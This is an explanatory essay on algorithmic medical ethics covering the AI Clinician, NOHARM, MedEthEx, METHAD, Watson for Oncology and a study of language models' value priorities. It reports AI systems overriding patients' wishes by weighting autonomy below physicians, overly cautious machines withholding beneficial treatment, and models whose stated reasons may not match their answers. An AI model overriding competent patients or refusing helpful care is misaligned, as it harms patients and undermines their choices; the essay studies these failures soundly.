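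*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends asymmetric weights. It proves that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that people rank everything that would happen under each option, not just what does happen. It also argues that averaging over chance first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose, generally removes the asymmetry. The proof refutes the charge of incoherence, but consistent preferences can still be foolish, as they would be for someone who consistently kept the more dangerous gun.

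With more than two options, counting the people harmed can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three ways of managing tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, 1/6 of patients die and 5/6 keep a dormant infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant disease.
- With weak antibiotics, 1/6 are cured without side effects and 5/6 develop a less resistant form.

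Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit at least as many patients as they harm, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. This circular ranking arises partly because the method counts a small setback the same as a death. Richens and colleagues' objective avoids it by measuring the size of each harm and comparing every option with the same default, which gives each option a single score. The choice of default then matters a great deal, as it did for the hospital that already used B.

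Counterfactual harm seems better as a reason to investigate than as a quantity to optimise. It explains why we should want to know whom B kills, and it is a reasonable way to choose between treatments with equal survival rates. But if a system gives heavy weight to a number that nobody can measure, many more patients may die.

### Limits and penalties in the AI Clinician

A more practical method is to list the actions that doctors consider dangerous, then forbid or penalise them. The developers of the AI Clinician tried this after a safety researcher pointed out that the original system had no fixed rules to stop it making obviously dangerous decisions. Two of the developers describe this in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022).

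In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards and checked how often they had occurred under doctors' care.

| Hazard | Decisions where it could arise | Doctors took the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
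| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid for a patient already overloaded with it | 9,409 | 37.4% |

They then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, a figure chosen by trial and error. Doctors had made such decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records, or 2.2%. The original system recommended them at 20,079 points and the retrained one at 18,929, or 1.9%. The retrained system's total was 12% lower than the doctors' but only about 6% lower than the original system's.

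The effect was small partly because the system could still choose dangerous actions if it accepted a penalty. Survival scored 200 points more than death, so a dangerous action was still worth taking if it seemed to raise the chance of survival by more than about 15 percentage points. Leaving very low blood pressure untreated may well have looked that beneficial in the records, because doctors tended to do so for patients who were otherwise less ill and so more likely to survive anyway.

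A hard limit would remove the dangerous options altogether, but some patients need them. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Blocking the action and calling a doctor would probably be better, because the doctor can see why a patient is an exception.

The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the doctors. It fell partly because the penalties reduce the total. The estimates also come from off-policy evaluation, which has the weaknesses that critics of the original system pointed out. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether avoiding the hazards improved patients' outcomes. They found that the original system gave too much vasopressor less often than doctors did, but in the 2026 comparison on newer records, the same method gave too much far more often. The two studies defined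 the error differently, however.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for any machine that scores only actions and their actual outcomes, some change in circumstances would lead it to cause needless harm. This suggests that a list of penalties also needs revision as patients and treatments change.

### Measuring harm from language models

The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of doses, so its developers could define the dangerous ones in advance. A language model can recommend almost anything, so in *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) drew up a separate list of possible actions for each patient. They adapted 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had written to specialists for advice, and added 1,000 variants with medically irrelevant changes. Panels of physicians rated the appropriateness of 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. For a simple urinary infection,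 for example, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate, while opioids are not. Recommending an inappropriate action is an error of commission, and leaving out an appropriate one is an error of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

The team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend an important test or treatment, and relatively few were recommendations of something harmful.

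These figures measure potential harm, since no patient received the advice. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might supply without prompting. The rates therefore apply best to a doctor who treats the answer as a complete plan.

Doctors leave things out too. In a randomised study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with access to AI and some without. Access improved their plans, but they often omitted the AI's good recommendations and still scored below the leading models working alone. If they had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the AI's.

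Researchers are now trying to measure harm on a larger scale by using AI models as judges. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a panel of models that produced 99,715 scores for 2,849 medical answers, or 35 per answer. It also cites an earlier study in which models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Averaging a panel's scores can reduce the effect of individual models' quirks, but the average means little when the scores differ this much. The NOHARM grader's ratings agreed with physicians' ratings about as well as physicians' ratings agreed with each other, probably because the grader only had to compare answers with a list that specialists had already rated.

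### Omissions and the cost of caution

It is debatable whether an omission is a harm, since preventing and removing harm are part of beneficence. If every omission were a harm, a machine would harm patients whenever it gave less than the best care, and non-maleficence would no longer be a separate duty from beneficence.

Whether an omission leaves a patient worse off depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot that fails to recommend an urgent scan has done harm compared with a competent doctor who would have ordered it, but not compared with giving no advice. The doctor is the right comparison if the patient relied on the chatbot instead of seeing one. A stranger at a bus stop who fails to notice your melanoma hasn't harmed you, but a dermatologist who misses it during an examination plausibly has, because you will stop looking for help. For someone who could not have seen a doctor anyway,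 the chatbot's incomplete advice may be a benefit.

Omissions should therefore count as harm when people rely on the machine. Researchers should report them separately from harmful advice, because reducing one can increase the other. A model that recommends every test will omit little but expose many patients to needless procedures. When Wu and colleagues prompted the systems to be more complete, the general-purpose models improved but the clinical tools got worse.

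Counting only harmful advice would have the opposite fault, because a machine could get a perfect score by recommending nothing. Wu and colleagues included this option as a comparison and found that it risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested.

Excessive caution is also harder to notice than recklessness. In the trial with 50% survival untreated and 80% treated, a machine that assumed the worst and gave harm a weight of 3 would withhold the drug, and 30 more people in every 100 would die. Doctors would record the disease as the cause of death, so nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate the machine, whereas a single death from drug B might well lead to an inquiry. If a hospital reviewed only the deaths its treatments caused, and didn't estimate how many patients had died for lack of treatment, it would therefore tend to make its machine more cautious after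 every review.

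## Weighing benefit, harm and refusal by algorithm

When a patient refuses a treatment that would do far more good than harm, beneficence conflicts with respect for autonomy. Both are prima facie duties, so someone has to judge which is stronger in each case. The sepsis systems' designers mostly avoided this problem because their data contained nothing about what patients wanted. Two other groups addressed it directly with programs that apply Beauchamp and Childress's principles to a patient's case and learn from ethicists how to balance them.

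### MedEthEx

*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presented a prototype adviser for health care workers. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the worker must either accept his decision or try again to change his mind. Forced treatment is not an option, so the most the program can do against his autonomy is recommend that the worker talk to him again.

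The program scores each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, the companion paper from the same year, explains the method with a man who refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a deadly infection. In one version he has an irrational fear of medicines. In the other, his long-standing religious beliefs forbid them. The scores are:

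| Duty | Try again | Accept a refusal from fear | Accept a refusal from religious belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Ethicists say that the health care worker should try again with the frightened man but accept the religious man's decision. The medical stakes are the same, so the program can distinguish the cases only by autonomy. Accepting the decision scores higher on autonomy than trying again, by 2 points for the frightened man and 3 for the religious man. A 3-point difference is therefore enough to decide in favour of accepting, but the other duties can outweigh a 2-point difference.

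The program learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that fits a set of examples. Roughly, it starts with the rule that any action supersedes any other, then tightens the rule until it no longer gives an answer that the ethicists rejected.

Suppose the infection threatens only mild complications. If the man refuses on religious grounds, the gap is still 3 and less is at stake than before, so the health care worker should accept his refusal. If he refuses out of fear, the gap is 2. The first two cases don't establish whether a mild harm is enough to justify trying again, so the program needs more examples.

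With those examples, the program arrived at a rule that Anderson and colleagues thought no ethicist had stated before. A health care worker should challenge a refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of non-maleficence or a serious violation of beneficence. If $\Delta$ is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, she should try again when

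$$\Delta_{\text{autonomy}} \ge -2 \quad\text{and}\quad (\Delta_{\text{non-maleficence}} \ge 1 \ \text{ or }\ \Delta_{\text{beneficence}} \ge 3).$$

The rule makes non-maleficence the stricter duty, since a small harm justifies another attempt but a small loss of benefit doesn't. Under the rule, no amount of benefit can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal, so respect for autonomy in this dilemma no longer functions as a prima facie duty once the patient's decision is autonomous enough.

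Anderson and colleagues gave the program four of the 18 possible cases as training examples, and the rule it learned gave the correct answer for the other 14. There are 18 because accepting the refusal can score 0, −1 or −2 on non-maleficence, the same on beneficence, and +1 or +2 on autonomy (3 × 3 × 2). The rule is to accept in all nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous and in two of the others, and to try again in the remaining seven. An ethicist could have judged all 18 cases by hand in an afternoon, because the designers had already reduced each patient to three coarse scores.

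Those scores also rest on an unstated answer to a disputed question. If the frightened man turns down an antibiotic and develops mild complications, it is unclear whether the health care worker who accepted his decision has harmed him or only failed to benefit him. Under the rule, she should try again if she counts the complications as harm, but accept his decision if she counts them as a small missed benefit. The program doesn't determine whether an omission is a harm, so the person who enters the scores decides the case.

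### The reminder robot

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson later applied the method to EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine, and put it on Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor enters when each medicine is due, how much good the medicine does, how much harm missing a dose could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear.

The robot recalculates the scores as time passes. Suppose missing a heart tablet could do serious harm after four hours, and the risk grows steadily. The violation of non-maleficence then rises from 0 when the tablet is due to 1 after two hours and 2 after four. When the patient first refuses, the robot leaves him alone, because another reminder so soon would intrude on his autonomy for little gain. It reminds him again later. If he still refuses and is about to come to harm or lose a considerable benefit,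 it informs the doctor, which intrudes on his autonomy more than a reminder does.

The robot was a real advance on MedEthEx because it acts on its conclusions and can change them as the danger grows. But the doctor enters information only about the medicine, not about the patient's reason for refusing it, which was the only difference between the two antibiotic cases. The robot would therefore give the same reminders, and send the same report to the doctor, whether a man had stopped taking his tablets out of settled religious conviction or out of fear.

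### METHAD

METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) covers far more situations, including abortion, consent by children and the withdrawal of life support. For each, it assesses only whether a particular treatment should go ahead. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) rejected strict rules like those of MedEthEx because many facts about patients are matters of degree. They also rejected deep neural networks, which need a great many examples and are hard to interpret.

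They chose a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of named factors joined by weighted links. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes hold facts about the patient, such as whether she is an adult, and others stand for the principles. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplied by the weights of the links, and an S-shaped function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

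$$x_j^{\text{new}} = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i\Big), \qquad \text{for example } f(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The network repeats this until the values settle. The last node then gives a recommendation from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

A simplified example with invented weights shows how much they can affect the recommendation. Suppose only two things influence the final node, a large benefit with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 3, and a competent refusal with a value of 1 and a weight of −2. The total is 0.7 and the recommendation 0.67, so METHAD would advise treating the patient against her will. If the refusal had a weight of −4, the total would be −1.3 and the recommendation 0.21.

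Meier and colleagues chose the weights with a genetic algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that best reproduce the ethicists' answers, combines them into new sets, and occasionally makes a random change.

### The twenty questions

METHAD defines beneficence by the gains in life expectancy and quality of life. The user enters the expected size and probability of each gain. METHAD also accounts for what would happen without the treatment, because an extra month can mean much more to one patient than to another. A slider records whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one.

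Non-maleficence covers losses in the same two quantities. The user enters how much the treatment might shorten the patient's life or reduce its quality, how likely that harm is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk. For the 82-year-old deciding about dialysis, the 26 extra weeks would count under beneficence and the lost good days under non-maleficence.

This is better than using QALYs in one respect, because the slider lets him decide how many weeks of life a good day is worth. Keeping gains and losses in separate nodes also lets the network give harm extra weight, as Richens and colleagues' harm-averse machine does. But if he cares about something other than length or quality of life, such as dying at home, it has to be counted as one of the two or left out.

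The questions about autonomy are more detailed. METHAD has four levels of decision-making capacity instead of the usual two, so that a confused patient's wishes can still count to some extent. If her capacity is impaired, the questions cover whether she left written instructions and how well they fit the present decision, and then how well any surrogate knows her wishes. If nobody knows what she would want, METHAD should rely on beneficence and non-maleficence alone.

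Meier and colleagues left out the fourth principle, justice, because libertarians, egalitarians and utilitarians disagree about how to distribute health care fairly, and national health systems also differ. METHAD is therefore limited to the individual patient, and the user has to decide whether a treatment costs too much.

In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) call METHAD's omission of justice a missed opportunity, and think any such algorithm is unethical if it ignores justice. They argue that social and economic conditions are connected to the other factors in an ethical judgement. That seems true of at least one of METHAD's inputs. If a woman declines an operation because she can't afford to miss work, her refusal is less than fully autonomous because money is unfairly distributed. A user who enters "fully capable" describes her mental state accurately but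 omits her main reason for refusing.

On the other hand, if the system had included a theory of justice, hospitals that rejected that theory could not have used the system. A patient would also find it hard to trust an adviser that weighed the hospital's budget against her treatment without telling her.

### Results and the refusal error

Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on cases from textbooks and other published collections. Where a source included no verdict, their own ethics team decided what a hospital ethics committee would most likely have said. They had only 69 cases, so they added copies with one detail changed to help the network learn which details matter. They trained on two-thirds of the cases and tested on the remaining third, and repeated this with different splits.

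METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would agree about half the time, and always recommending treatment might do better if most of the textbook answers favoured it. The results varied widely between types of case.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
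| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The last figure means little because it comes from three cases. The low score on futile treatment is more worrying, since families and doctors often disagree about when to stop.

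METHAD originally did worst on refusals, which are now its best category. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, its recommendation was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer, so it leaned towards treatment even though the patient had the right to refuse. In most of the training cases, a large benefit with little risk came with a recommendation to treat. Patients usually want such treatments too, so the network had few examples from which to learn that a refusal can override everything else.

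Meier and colleagues fixed this by adding more variations in which autonomy is the deciding factor. In one later example, the network's recommendation first jumps towards treatment because of the benefit, then falls below the threshold as the patient's decision-making capacity takes effect.

Adding examples evidently helped, but it is an odd way to protect a right, because it shifts the weights without guaranteeing the result. An unusually large benefit might still outweigh a refusal. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that the law protects informed refusal by a patient with full capacity, so a programmer could prevent METHAD from recommending treatment in such cases and use the network for the rest. This would also fit Groll's view of refusals as demands, but someone would still have to judge whether the patient has full capacity.

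### Opinions as training data

On *METHAD*, their project's web page, Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 responses from other writers. According to PhilArchive, the team's published reply sorts these into criticisms of how they developed the system and arguments about the broader question of whether anyone should use such a system.

One objection is that the ethicists' verdicts are only opinions. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare METHAD with software that detects lung cancer. The software can outperform radiologists because its training includes early scans in which they missed cancers that were discovered later. No later test reveals that an ethics committee was wrong, so a system that learns only from committees' verdicts can at best imitate them.

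Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, accept that committees' decisions are not morally objective and aim to reproduce the advice committees typically give as closely as possible. This fairly answers the charge that METHAD confuses agreement with truth. It also makes the claim of "75% accurate" considerably weaker, because it then means that METHAD predicted the ethicists' view three times out of four.

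A system that imitates a committee can still be useful when no committee is available, such as at night. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues agree, and add that a system trained on the verdicts of many committees might even out their individual mistakes. They have more serious doubts about hard cases, because most of METHAD's training cases have fairly obvious answers, and a trade-off that is acceptable in an easy case may be wrong in a difficult one.

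Their example is Charlie Gard, a British baby with a rare genetic disease, whose parents wanted an experimental treatment. Doctors had to consider whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life justified three months of painful intensive care. A network that had learned from routine operations to accept short-term pain for long-term benefit would have no way to determine whether pain and benefit should be weighed the same way in his case.

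Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest training a system on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases, so that it might learn how intentions, harms and benefits interact. This would reduce the influence of a few ethicists, but the system would still be learning from opinions. A more promising suggestion is to have the tool show which weights lead it to recommend treatment and which lead it to recommend stopping, so that parents and doctors would at least know what they disagreed about.

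### Who fills in the scores

Another objection, from Coin and Dubljević (2022) in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, is that the numbers entered into METHAD are subjective, so its advice will vary with who enters them. A physician with a low opinion of life with a disability, like most of those in the US survey mentioned earlier, could enter a large loss of quality of life for a treatment that leaves a patient in a wheelchair. The patient would have entered a small one, and METHAD would process either number equally well.

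Meier and colleagues anticipated part of this. They know that outsiders tend to underestimate the quality of life of disabled people, so they let users choose a questionnaire suited to the illness and recommend that patients help to fill in the answers. This is good practice, but unconscious or confused patients can't help, and many of the cases that reach ethics committees involve such patients.

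Coin and Dubljević also argue that METHAD is biased towards intervention because it counts a recommendation of exactly 0.5 as approval. This affects only exact ties, which must be very rare. Their underlying point about uncertainty is stronger, since recommendations of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "treat" even though the first is very weak. Meier and colleagues reply, in effect, that users see the number and can give borderline cases more scrutiny. It would be simpler to have METHAD return "ask the committee" for anything between, say, 0.4 and 0.6.

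### Weights and reasons

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues hold that a good decision in clinical ethics must be transparent as well as right, so the patient must be given reasons that justify it. They think METHAD could help if doctors used it as an aid, because it shows which factors it used and how much weight it gave each, while people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they come from. Even a committee that rejected METHAD's advice could benefit, since it would have to explain why beneficence should carry more weight than METHAD gave it.

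But a weight gives only part of the reason for a recommendation. Suppose the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects. In a similar case, METHAD recommended continuing, as did the ethicists. The doctor can tell the parents that the benefit scored high and that their child is too young to decide. If they ask why the benefit should outweigh months of sickness, the doctor can learn from the network only that these weights best matched the verdicts in the textbooks. The doctor would have to supply the rest of the reason, perhaps that the child will probably recover and have decades of life ahead.

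*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (2025) adds the worry that if a hospital gives such a program enough authority to be useful, its staff may be unable to resist bad advice. Meier and colleagues never proposed giving METHAD that authority. They say that people must be able to override or appeal its decisions, and Meier told Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* that the team did not set out to replace human decision-making. They suggested using it to train students or to give families informal guidance in minor cases.

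### Comparison with language models

Since then, general-purpose chatbots have largely overtaken purpose-built ethics advisers. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* quotes the bioethicist Craig Klugman, who worries that staff may use AI to avoid ethics consultations, since an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague and less likely to challenge them. Researchers now test the chatbots on ethical dilemmas. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) uses cases about patient autonomy, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* compares the advice of different models.

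Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, compared METHAD with ChatGPT using a test published by Rahimzadeh and colleagues in 2023. In the test, a woman in labour at 36 weeks refuses a caesarean section, although a complication endangers both her and the baby. ChatGPT discussed the four principles one by one. In Meier's view, it handled beneficence and justice well but made serious mistakes about autonomy and non-maleficence. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what her doctors recommended. It also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake alone would be ethically equivalent to overriding it when the baby's life was also at stake.

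Meier holds that only the danger to the baby could justify overriding the pregnant woman's refusal. Even that justification is disputed, and English law lets a competent woman refuse a caesarean when the baby may die as a result. But a refusal that endangers a baby is plainly different from one that endangers only the patient, and an adviser that treats them alike leaves out the main difficulty in the case.

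METHAD's worst error was also to give too little weight to a competent patient's refusal, and Meier finds it interesting that two such different systems made a similar error. The similarity may be a coincidence, since ChatGPT's error was seen in only one case and has no established explanation, while the cause of METHAD's is known. That version of ChatGPT is also several generations out of date, and Meier warns that a model's successors may not share its faults.

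Meier doesn't give the two systems comparable scores, because METHAD takes up to twenty numbers and returns one, while ChatGPT takes a description and returns an essay. METHAD gives a definite recommendation, and anyone can inspect its weights, but it can't explain the recommendation in words. ChatGPT can give a long explanation, but the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced its answer. In the caesarean case, ChatGPT recommended neither course and told the doctors to weigh the principles. He would like a tool that gives both a definite judgement and a justification in words, and would leave real decisions to people until such tools are more accurate.

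### The part that was automated

In both MedEthEx and METHAD, the machine learned how to turn scores into a verdict. People chose the duties and the scale, supplied the verdicts it learned from, and scored each new patient. Scoring the patient is usually the hardest of these tasks, as it would be if the 82-year-old refused dialysis and his doctor asked MedEthEx whether to try again.

She first has to decide whether his refusal is fully autonomous. It probably is if he has visited a dialysis unit and thought about it for weeks, and under the rule, she should then accept it. If he has never seen a unit and is terrified of needles, it probably isn't, and the other scores matter. Suppose she thinks that respecting his decision would not harm him. She must then judge how much benefit he would lose by giving up 26 weeks of life for more good days. Under the rule, she should try again if she judges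 the loss serious, and accept his refusal if she judges it minor or sees no loss. A hedonist and a doctor who prizes survival would enter different numbers, so the whole dispute about what is good for him takes place before the program starts.

A language model could now read his notes, talk to him about his fears and propose the scores itself. That would automate much more of the judgement than MedEthEx or METHAD did. His doctor could still check the result. She could work out the verdict from the scores on paper, but she would need to question the model about why it called the loss minor.

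## Whose values decide the advice: the model's or the patient's

If the doctor uses a language model to score the 82-year-old's refusal of dialysis, the model has to put some value on 26 weeks of life. Unless someone asks the patient what those weeks are worth to him, that value will come from the model. McDougall (2019) raised this problem in *Computer knows best?*, before doctors had language models. She argued that if the value judgements in a system that recommends treatment are "fixed and covert", medicine risks returning to paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best.

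### Watson for Oncology

McDougall's example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It took details from the patient's medical record and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). According to McDougall's description, quoted at length in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), Watson ranked the options by disease-free survival, meaning how long patients live without the cancer coming back. Doctors could also look up side effects.

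Suppose a violinist has had surgery for bowel cancer. One course of chemotherapy gives her a 75% chance of being free of cancer in five years but may leave her fingers permanently numb. A milder course gives her a 70% chance without that risk. (These figures are invented.) Ranking the treatments by disease-free survival puts the stronger course first, although she might gladly accept the lower chance to keep playing. The ranking is paternalistic because it doesn't take her wishes into account.

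McDougall's remedy is value-flexible AI, which responds to each patient's values and treatment goals. A value-flexible Watson would prompt the violinist for what she most wanted to protect and rank the two courses accordingly. METHAD's slider between a longer life and a better one is a crude version of this. McDougall also thought value-flexible AI could support shared decisions better than a hurried consultation does if it prompted patients to think about their values.

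In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci argued that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how large data sets could make medicine more personal, and failed to distinguish advice from decisions. McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she had described opportunities as well as risks and was not predicting a catastrophe.

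The objection about personal medicine seems weak. Better data might show how likely the violinist's own fingers are to go numb, but not how much she would mind. The objection about advice is stronger, since her oncologist could ignore the ranking. However, Di Nucci and colleagues later acknowledged that Watson supported doctors partly by ranking treatments itself, so its influence could range from very little to full control. If her oncologist reads out only the green list, the ranking has largely determined the decision.

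The studies that IBM used to promote Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors, not whether its recommendations suited patients' values. In an Indian study, Watson agreed with a panel of oncologists in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases, with its amber options counted as agreement. A study in Thailand found 83% agreement overall and traced some of the disagreement to local doctors' preference for non-American guidelines, especially for stomach cancer. Watson had been trained by oncologists at one New York hospital and had apparently picked up some of their local habits.

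Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a better measure. They distinguish decisional autonomy from practical autonomy. The way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while practical autonomy depends more on how Watson produces its knowledge. A misleading ranking could distort the violinist's decision. If nobody had collected data on numb fingers, she would have trouble acting on her values even with a neutral display.

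They then compare Watson with patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. Researchers often judge these aids by value-congruence, or how well patients' choices match what they say they care about. The same test would work for any medical adviser. If, after seeing Watson's list, patients who cared most about their hands chose the stronger chemotherapy as often as everyone else, the list would probably be doing harm.

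Watson's priority was at least easy to find, because its developers had chosen it. How a language model weighs survival against numb fingers results from training on huge amounts of text and from later adjustments, without anyone choosing it, so researchers have to infer it from the model's recommendations.

### Inferring values from choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, edited many and rejected 60. Each case states what the patient or the patient's representative wants.

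Every option has a tag for each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. The tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives a difference $\Delta_v$ between −2 and 2 for each principle $v$. Chandak and colleagues then look for the weights $w_v$ that best explain someone's choices across all 50 cases, using

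$$\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v,$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option. A person who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, whatever it costs in other respects, will get a large weight for autonomy.

In one case, a psychiatric emergency, the doctor must decide whether to hold a patient in hospital against his will. The hold is tagged as promoting beneficence and non-maleficence and violating autonomy and justice. Suppose that letting him go does the reverse, so that the two options differ by 2 or −2 on each principle. Chandak and colleagues publish the weights as shares that add up to 100%, but we can use the shares to calculate the weights relative to autonomy, which are all we need for this case.

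| Principle | Difference (hold minus release) | GPT-5.2's weight | Physicians' pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Beneficence | +2 | 0.630 | −0.111 |
| Non-maleficence | +2 | 0.179 | −0.284 |
| Justice | −2 | 0.221 | −0.320 |
| **Weighted total** | | **1.176** | **−0.150** |

GPT-5.2's total of 1.176 corresponds to a probability of about 76% that it would recommend the hold. The physicians' total of −0.150 corresponds to about 46%. With Claude Opus 4.5's weights the probability would be about 78%, and with DeepSeek Chat's only 26%, so whether the patient is held could depend on which model the hospital bought. All four figures are predictions from the fitted weights, not answers that anyone gave.

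### Twelve models and twenty-five physicians

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave each case to each of 12 models ten times, at a setting that lets answers vary. Eleven models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. When they removed the instruction to choose an option, ten of the models still recommended one about 99% of the time.

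Twenty-five US physicians also answered all the cases and often disagreed. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.244, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians most.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because it sets one model's repeated answers against single answers from 25 different physicians. A single physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times. Still, the study does establish that asking a model again is no substitute for a second opinion.

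The models also differed from one another. Qwen 3 Max gave beneficence 67% of its total weight, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave non-maleficence 53%. Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's profile was from the physicians' pooled profile, and counted a model as within the physicians' range if its distance was no greater than the 95th percentile for individual physicians. Eight of the 12 models were within that range. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians.

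This test is not very demanding, because individual physicians' weights for autonomy ranged from 17% to 81%. Under a different statistical method, eight models probably fell outside the range, instead of four. All 12 models, including those that passed, gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. Since every case stated the patient's wishes, this suggests that the models were more likely than the physicians to recommend something other than what the patient wanted.

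The exact percentages are less reliable than they look, because they depend on the tags. When eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. In 83% of disagreements, one physician thought the principle was involved and the other thought it wasn't. They rarely disagreed about whether an option promoted or violated a principle. In the psychiatric case, for example, physicians could disagree about whether holding one man in hospital is a question of justice at all.

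Chandak and colleagues recalculated the profiles with the new tags. Only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority, and only two kept the same order for all four principles. But the models that had differed most from the physicians mostly still did. So we can be fairly confident that GPT-5.2's priorities differed from the panel's, and much less confident that it gave beneficence 68% of the weight. The panel was also a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals, and other doctors might have different priorities.

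Profiles also change from one version of a model to the next. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its weight for autonomy was 12%, about twice GPT-5.2's and just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. A hospital that updated its software could therefore change its advice on when to override patients without anyone deciding to.

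### One set of values for everyone

As a group, the 12 models were about as varied as the physicians, but a patient consults only the one her hospital or phone provides. Chandak and colleagues use the term "deployment monoculture" for the risk that arises when many patients rely on the same model. A doctor with unusual priorities affects a few thousand patients, some of whom will see another doctor, while a popular model with the same priorities could affect millions.

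Physicians' disagreement does not mean a model should recommend each option as often as they do. For example, 1,000 patients might face a choice on which physicians split 55 to 45 in favor of the first option. Judged by the patients' own values, 700 would be better off with the first option and 300 with the second. If the physicians' advice is unrelated to their patients' values, about 520 patients will get advice that suits them (55% of the 700 and 45% of the 300). A model that always recommends the first option will suit 700, and one that always recommends the second will suit 300. A value-flexible model could in principle suit all 1,000.

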